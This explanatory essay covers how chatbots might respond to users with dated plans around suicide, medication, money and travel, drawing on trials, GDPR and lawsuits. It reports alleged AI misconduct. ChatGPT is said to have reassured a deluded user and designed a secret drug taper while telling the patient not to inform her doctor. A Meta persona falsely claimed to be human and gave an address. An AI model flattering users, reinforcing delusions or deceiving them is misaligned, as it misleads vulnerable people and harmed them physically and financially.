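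Later results are mixed. *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care*, a 2022 editorial, cites a meta-analysis that added five studies of such "caring contacts" and found no overall reduction in suicide. At two years, two studies showed a lower risk and one a higher risk. MDedge's *What effect can caring message intervention have* reports that when the American veterans' health service sent caring letters, deaths did not fall, but more veterans used outpatient mental health care.

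A broader review is more favourable. Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, combined 23 trials and found that the odds of another attempt were 28% lower among people who received brief therapy, follow-up contacts or both. After a correction for studies that may be missing, the reduction was 16%, which could be due to chance. The review does not give a separate estimate for letters and calls, and only one of the 36 trials it covers used digital technology. Everyone in these trials had already attempted suicide, so they did not include people like the man, who has so far only made a plan.

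The evidence for follow-up calls from crisis lines is less rigorous. In 2018, Madelyn Gould and colleagues published interviews with 550 people whom counsellors had phoned back after a call to the American Lifeline. About 80% said the follow-up had helped stop them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, and people who agree to an interview may be the most grateful. But it suggests many callers welcome a follow-up call.

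### Whether the assistant should write first

Like the man, the patients in Motto and Bostrom's trial had turned down treatment, and the letters they were sent cost very little. Motto and Bostrom thought the letters worked by making people feel connected to somebody who was concerned about them. It would be easy to program a chatbot to message the man on Friday morning, but nobody has shown that an automatic message has the same effect. Companies also send notifications to bring users back to their apps, and they could describe almost any such message as care.

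The man's beliefs make this riskier. He thinks a machine in his flat carries messages meant for him. When another machine lights up and addresses him by name on the day he has chosen, he could take it as the signal he was waiting for.

The assistant should ask the user on Tuesday whether he would like a message on Friday, and agree with him on the time and wording. If he says no, it should not send one. If he says yes, the message should be short and familiar, include a crisis line's number, and keep the word "suicide" out of the preview on his locked screen. A call from a friend would be better, partly because the friend would notice if he didn't pick up, and the assistant can help him arrange one.

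If the man does not return after Friday, the assistant can't tell why. He may have harmed himself or gone into hospital. He may also have deleted the app, felt embarrassed, or spent the weekend with his sister. Suppose that 1,000 users disclose a dated plan, that ten harm themselves so badly that they do not return, and that a fifth of the other 990 also stay away for a week. Of the 208 silent users, ten, or about 5%, harmed themselves that badly. On these invented figures, that is about five times the rate among all 1,000 users, but about 95% of the silent users stayed away for other reasons.

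Silence is too weak a reason to send the police to every user who stops replying, and by then it may be too late to help. It does justify a second look by a reviewer if the case was already serious on Thursday. If the user has named a trusted contact, the company could ask that person to get in touch with him, though it would be better to do this before Friday. Silence is also no reason to delete the note early or mark the case as resolved.

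### The law on stored notes

In the European Union, a note about a suicide plan would almost certainly count as health data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it reveals a person's mental health. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing such data unless an exception applies, and none fits perfectly.

The most obvious exception is explicit consent. A company could ask for it when the user first switches on memory, as OpenAI does with trusted contacts. Consent given on Tuesday night would be less convincing, because a frightened man may agree to anything. He could also withdraw it on Thursday. Another exception covers data needed to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An adult who can type a clear refusal may not qualify, even if he is delusional. Countries can also create exceptions by law for reasons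 of substantial public interest. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR, allows processing without consent to safeguard adults at risk. As with Samaritans' safeguarding policy, it is uncertain whether he would count as one.

The GDPR also requires companies to keep data accurate, to keep no more than they need, and to tell people how long they will keep it or how they will decide that. Telling people only that their data is kept for "a limited time" would probably not be specific enough, although a company could supply the details elsewhere. People can also ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected.

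The right to deletion has exceptions. OpenAI promises in its privacy policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, to remove deleted data within 30 days unless it needs the data for longer for security, safety or legal reasons. A safety note could fall under that exception. Temporary chats do not create or update ordinary memories, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In the United States, the rules depend heavily on the state.

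Users are likely to have mixed feelings about this. Some would be relieved not to have to tell the story again, while others would stop confiding in the assistant or open a second account. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, even though preventing suicide often requires sharing information. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users and mental health professionals wanted chatbots to explain early what they can and cannot do.

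A secret note is especially dangerous for someone who thinks he is being watched, because if he discovers it, he will be right. The assistant should tell him on Tuesday:

> I'd like to remember what you told me about Friday in new chats, so the app will keep a short note. You can read and correct it. The app will delete it two weeks after Friday unless we talk about this again.

The company would have to keep each of those promises. It would also have to decide what to do if he asks on Thursday to delete the note. Deleting it at once would remove the protection the day before he needs it, but refusing would mean keeping a file on his mental health against his will. A reasonable compromise is to have a person review the request that day and postpone the deletion until shortly after Friday only if the danger still seems serious. The GDPR generally gives a company up to a month to answer such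 a request, though the company must not delay without good reason. The assistant should tell him about any postponement and the reason for it, then ask what made him want the note gone.

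## Dated plans about medicine, money, work and travel

OpenAI's safety notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not carry forward a user's message that he will stop taking his tablets on Monday or put his savings into an invention next week. Plans like these are usually legal and often sensible, but they can do lasting damage if they rest on a belief that a chatbot has helped to build up.

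### Why crisis rules do not cover them

A man who plans to resign on Friday would truthfully answer no to both of the 988 Lifeline's opening questions. Anthropic's banner and OpenAI's Trusted Contact respond to suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI notifies the police only about an imminent and credible risk to other people. These limits are reasonable because most people who resign know what they are doing, few would confide in a chatbot that told their relatives whenever they considered resigning, and the police would have no grounds to stop them.

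Finance comes closest to having a safeguard for lawful plans. American brokers must make reasonable efforts to get each customer to name a trusted contact. A rule from FINRA, their regulator, also lets them delay a withdrawal if they reasonably suspect that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older or has an impairment. The first hold can last up to 15 business days and can be extended. The rule is meant to stop thieves, so brokers generally can't use it just because they think a customer is making a mistake. Chatbot companies have no equivalent, so the model's reply is nearly the only safeguard.

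### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died on 12 February 2026 after coming off lamotrigine, a medicine that prevents seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

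Wan had lived with epilepsy since her youth. Around 2021 her medicines became less effective, and she started having seizures almost every day. She went on leave from Amazon and mostly stayed at home. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, writes that she began using ChatGPT in 2023, saw it as a friend, and by 2025 was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it.

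She had hidden a dose change from her doctor before. When she wanted to take less of an antidepressant, she asked ChatGPT whether they could cut the pills themselves without telling the doctor, and it replied that she could "absolutely do that". It called this a "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard.

Amazon laid her off in late 2025. She was having trouble with her memory and speech, feared this would keep her from finding work, and asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the lamotrigine. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days, then sped it up. Her parents allege that she had seizures and other symptoms as the dose fell, that ChatGPT told her the symptoms were part of her recovery, and that it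 once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

The New York Times obtained the chat logs and found that she had raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them. After she had stopped the drug, she asked whether she should start again and taper more slowly. ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day, according to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, 凤凰网's *患者与ChatGPT三年27万条对话* (2026). She needed to speak to a doctor that day, because a simple "yes" could also have been dangerous. Lamotrigine can cause a severe rash if someone returns to a full dose after a long enough gap.

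OpenAI responded that it had retired the model involved and that its newer models had improved. No court has decided whether the company is liable. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which means that doctors found no other explanation. Frequent seizures raise the risk of such a death, and Wan was already having them before the taper. Stopping the medicine raises the risk further, so the taper may well have contributed, but it will be hard to show that she would have lived without it.

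Her plan looked more careful than most dated plans because it was gradual and set a dose for each day. The schedule may have made it seem medically sound to her. It also left time to turn back, and she kept asking whether she should. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she had an epilepsy specialist and that her parents in China called regularly, so there were people she could have told.

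### A discovery and a journey

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, spent three weeks in May 2025 developing what he thought was a new kind of mathematics with ChatGPT. In August, the New York Times reported that he came to believe his formula could break the encryption that protects bank payments, and that he wrote to warn security experts and government agencies. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He then described the idea to Google's Gemini, which had no part in the earlier conversation and told him the chance of it being true was close to zero.

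Brooks is suing OpenAI and its chief executive in Los Angeles (Tech Justice Law Project, *Amended Complaint*, 2025). He claims that the delusion caused "devastating financial, reputational, and emotional harm" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called his case and the others filed alongside it "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing them. Brooks had no single date, but each warning he sent under his own name was hard to take back.

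In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, packed a bag to visit a woman in New York. The woman was in fact "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta ran on Facebook Messenger. Wongbandue had had a stroke some years earlier, and his family had noticed that he was becoming confused. Reuters published the chats that August and reported that the persona had repeatedly told him it was real, invited him over and given him an address.

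His wife tried to keep him at home and called the police, who told her they could not stop him. He fell in the dark on his way to the train and died three days later. The chat was labeled as AI, but the label was of little use to him while the persona claimed to be human. The chatbot needed to tell him that nobody would be at the address, and suggesting that he wait or bring a friend would not have been enough.

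### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made the best attempt so far to measure such cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, they looked for what they call situational disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

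A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. For beliefs, a severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or saying "I should have listened to my own intuition".

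| | What could go wrong | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets the AI decide what is right or important | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions or messages to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

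The last column can exceed the one before it because the researchers also looked for such signs in conversations with moderate potential. The row names are slightly confusing. A man who resigns because Claude has convinced him that his discovery will make him rich belongs in the first row, since his mistake is about the facts. The third row mostly concerns people who let Claude write their messages to partners or relatives and then wished they hadn't sent them.

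At a rate of 1 in 2,100 conversations, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. Some users acted on such beliefs, for example by ending relationships, moving home, filing documents or confronting people they thought were conspiring against them. Most of those who acted still held the belief at the end of the conversation. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average. A company that relies on ratings would therefore count some of its worst conversations as successes.

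The risk also varied by subject. In Anthropic's summary, roughly 0.6% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed signs of actual disempowerment, compared with 0.3% of those about health and fewer than 0.1% of those about business and finance or about careers. Cases like Brooks's may be much rarer than bad advice about a partner.

These rates are rough. A language model rated the conversations, and the researchers report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, that counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they would have missed anyone who acted on Claude's advice but didn't say so in the same conversation, and they think the rates of actual harm are probably higher as a result. The study covers only Claude, and its categories do not record whether a user had set a date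 or could undo what they had done.

### The right to take a risk

Adults are entitled to make decisions that other people think foolish, including refusing medical treatment. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids treating a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. An assistant that treats every bold plan as a sign of illness will insult the many users who are well, and they will stop telling it their plans.

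Caution can also be bad advice. For *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt recruited people who couldn't decide about a major change, such as leaving a job or a partner, and had them toss a coin. People whose toss came up for change were more likely to make the change, and those who made a major change were happier six months later than those who didn't. The participants were volunteers who reported their own happiness, and they were undecided, unlike a man who is certain he has a mission. Still, an assistant that always said "wait" would have given some of them bad advice.

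OpenAI made a related argument about access to information in response to a different lawsuit over medical advice. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT should never replace a doctor, but that blaming chatbots alone "risks getting in the way" of people who could use them to look after their health, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. His argument is reasonable for patients who want to understand a prescription or prepare for an appointment, but it is a weak defence of providing a schedule for stopping a drug in secret.

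John Stuart Mill, who wrote the classic defence of this kind of freedom in 1859, made an exception that fits these cases. If someone is about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought a passer-by could pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly. Wongbandue was walking to a train in the dark to visit a woman who did not exist. He would not have wanted to make that trip had he known, so telling him the truth would have served his own wishes.

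The assistant in the Friday case has a further obligation because, unlike a passer-by, it has spent weeks telling the man that the bridge is sound. Under long-standing American tort law, someone who creates a risk of physical harm, even innocently, must take reasonable care to prevent the harm once they realise the risk. It is not settled whether courts will apply this to a chatbot company, and the principle would not cover lost savings. The moral case is simpler. People give a good deal of weight to what a chatbot tells them. PPC Land reports that in another suit against OpenAI, over advice about drugs, parents allege that their son Sam told his mother ChatGPT "had to be right" because it had access to "everything on the internet".

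The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A man who makes a choice based on something false the assistant told him has little freedom in that choice, and correcting the error restores it. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can act entirely in line with their own values while badly mistaken about the facts. They also warn that an AI disempowers a user when it replaces his values with its own, however kindly. The assistant should therefore be firm about facts, especially ones it got wrong, but much more hesitant about what the user ought to want, and it should not decide for him that a secure job matters more than a year of painting.

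### How far the assistant should go

If a user wants to spend £50 on a telescope because he thinks a star is signalling to him, the assistant can say that it doesn't think so and then help him choose one. If he wants to remortgage the family home to build an observatory, it should do much more, because the loss would be hard to reverse and his family would share it. The assistant should also do more if it encouraged the belief, and act faster if he is signing the papers tomorrow. The steps below are a judgement based on the cases and studies above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

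The assistant should begin by saying specifically what is unsupported. Telling Brooks "I told you this formula works, but I haven't shown that it does, and no mathematician has checked it" might have helped, whereas "You may want to be careful" would not have. If the assistant made the unsupported claim, it should take it back in the same message.

The assistant can then ask what would change the user's mind, for example, "What would you expect to happen by Friday if this were wrong?" His answer could give him a way to test the belief before he spends any money. He may not have thought of a test, since Sharma and colleagues found that users whose beliefs Claude was distorting rarely tested them. If he says that nothing could change his mind, further argument is unlikely to help, and the assistant should focus on limiting what he could lose.

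That usually means a delay or a smaller version of the plan. An inventor can pay a specialist for a day's work before he commits his savings, and an employee can ask for unpaid leave. The assistant should explain what the user would learn by waiting, because a delay with no purpose just moves the date. There are two exceptions. Someone leaving a violent partner may be in more danger if they wait, and should talk to a domestic abuse service about how to leave safely. Trying a reduced dose of a prescribed drug can also be harmful, as Wan's case suggests.

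The assistant should suggest a particular person to talk to and say what to ask, because "talk to someone" is easy to ignore. That person should have nothing to gain from the plan and should hear all of it, including what the chatbot said. Brooks got his outside opinion from another chatbot. A model that hasn't seen the conversation can usefully check a factual claim, but a user can keep trying models until one agrees. A human expert is better when there is time to find one.

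| Plan | What he could not undo | A smaller or later version | Whom to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a prescribed drug on Monday | A seizure, a relapse or severe withdrawal | None without a prescriber's advice | The prescriber or a pharmacist |
| Put his savings into a discovery | Most of the money | Pay for an independent check | A specialist with no stake in it |
| Resign on Friday | The job, if the employer won't take him back | Take leave, or finish a test of the idea first | A friend who knows his finances |
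| Leave his partner this weekend | Trust, and perhaps the home | Stay with a friend for a week, unless he is in danger | A friend of both, or an abuse service |
| Travel to meet an online companion | An injury on the way, or money sent ahead | A live video call, then a public place | A relative, before he buys the ticket |

Finally, the assistant can decline to help carry out the plan, though for most lawful plans it shouldn't. Once it has given its view, it can help an adult write a resignation letter even if it thinks he is wrong to resign. It should refuse when he could be seriously and permanently harmed, when someone else would suffer from his mistake, or when the plan depends on a false belief that the assistant has encouraged. In that last case, helping would imply that it still believes him.

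Refusing to give a tapering schedule carries its own risk, because the user may simply stop taking the drug, which can be worse than tapering. When the assistant refuses, it should also say that stopping suddenly can be dangerous and help the user describe any side effects to their doctor. Wan's worries about her memory and speech were a good reason to ask for a different treatment. But a schedule from a chatbot would not be safe, because it can't examine her, see her test results or notice a seizure.

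### Version C: the medicine and the transmitter

In version C, the man says on Tuesday evening that on Friday he will quit his medicine and drive to the transmitter. The assistant should deal with the medicine first, because he could skip tonight's dose, whereas the drive is three days away. It might write:

> I told you the broadcasts were meant for you. I had no way of knowing that, and I don't think they are. I'm asking you to keep taking your medicine as prescribed until you've spoken to your doctor or a pharmacist. Stopping suddenly could make you ill, so I won't help you plan that. What do you take it for, and have you already missed any?

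His answer affects how urgent this is. If the medicine prevents seizures, missing it could be dangerous within days, especially if he is driving. If it is an antipsychotic, a relapse is more likely to take weeks or months, but the risk is large. In 2012 Stefan Leucht and colleagues combined 65 trials in people with schizophrenia and found that after about a year, 64% of those switched to a placebo had relapsed, compared with 27% of those who stayed on their drug. If he could safely do without the medicine, a pharmacist can tell him on Wednesday morning.

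If he has already stopped, the assistant should not tell him to go back to his usual dose, because some drugs are dangerous to restart that way. He should call a pharmacist, doctor or medical advice line tonight and say when he took his last dose. If he is confused or has had a seizure, he needs emergency care. He may want to be off the medicine because it makes him tired, a side effect his doctor may be able to fix. He may also want to be off it because it quietens the voices and he misses them, which is even more important for his doctor to know.

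The drive needs a lighter response. He is free to go and look at a transmitter, and if he finds a mast in a field he can turn round and come home. The assistant still helped to give him the reason for going, so it should not plan the route. It could write:

> Whether you go is up to you. I don't think anyone there is expecting you, so I won't plan the trip. What do you think will happen when you arrive?

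If he expects to stay there, or to "join" anyone, the assistant should ask whether he is thinking about killing himself, as in version A. If he only wants to see it, he could go in daylight with a friend who drives, stay outside the fence, and decide beforehand when they will leave. He could also say now what he would conclude if nothing happened, because otherwise he may decide only that he came on the wrong day.

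The assistant shouldn't offer the user directions for his trip on the condition that he keeps taking his tablets. He might agree and then stop taking them anyway, and the assistant would also have helped him make the trip. But if he is willing to give up only one part of the plan, the assistant should urge him to keep taking the tablets.

The two parts become one emergency if he is about to drive off alone after stopping a seizure medicine or going several nights without sleep. He could then kill someone on the road without meaning to. OpenAI's published rule on calling the police is about violence and does not clearly cover this. The assistant should ask him to give his keys to a neighbour or friend tonight, and tell him plainly that he could hurt other people if he drives.
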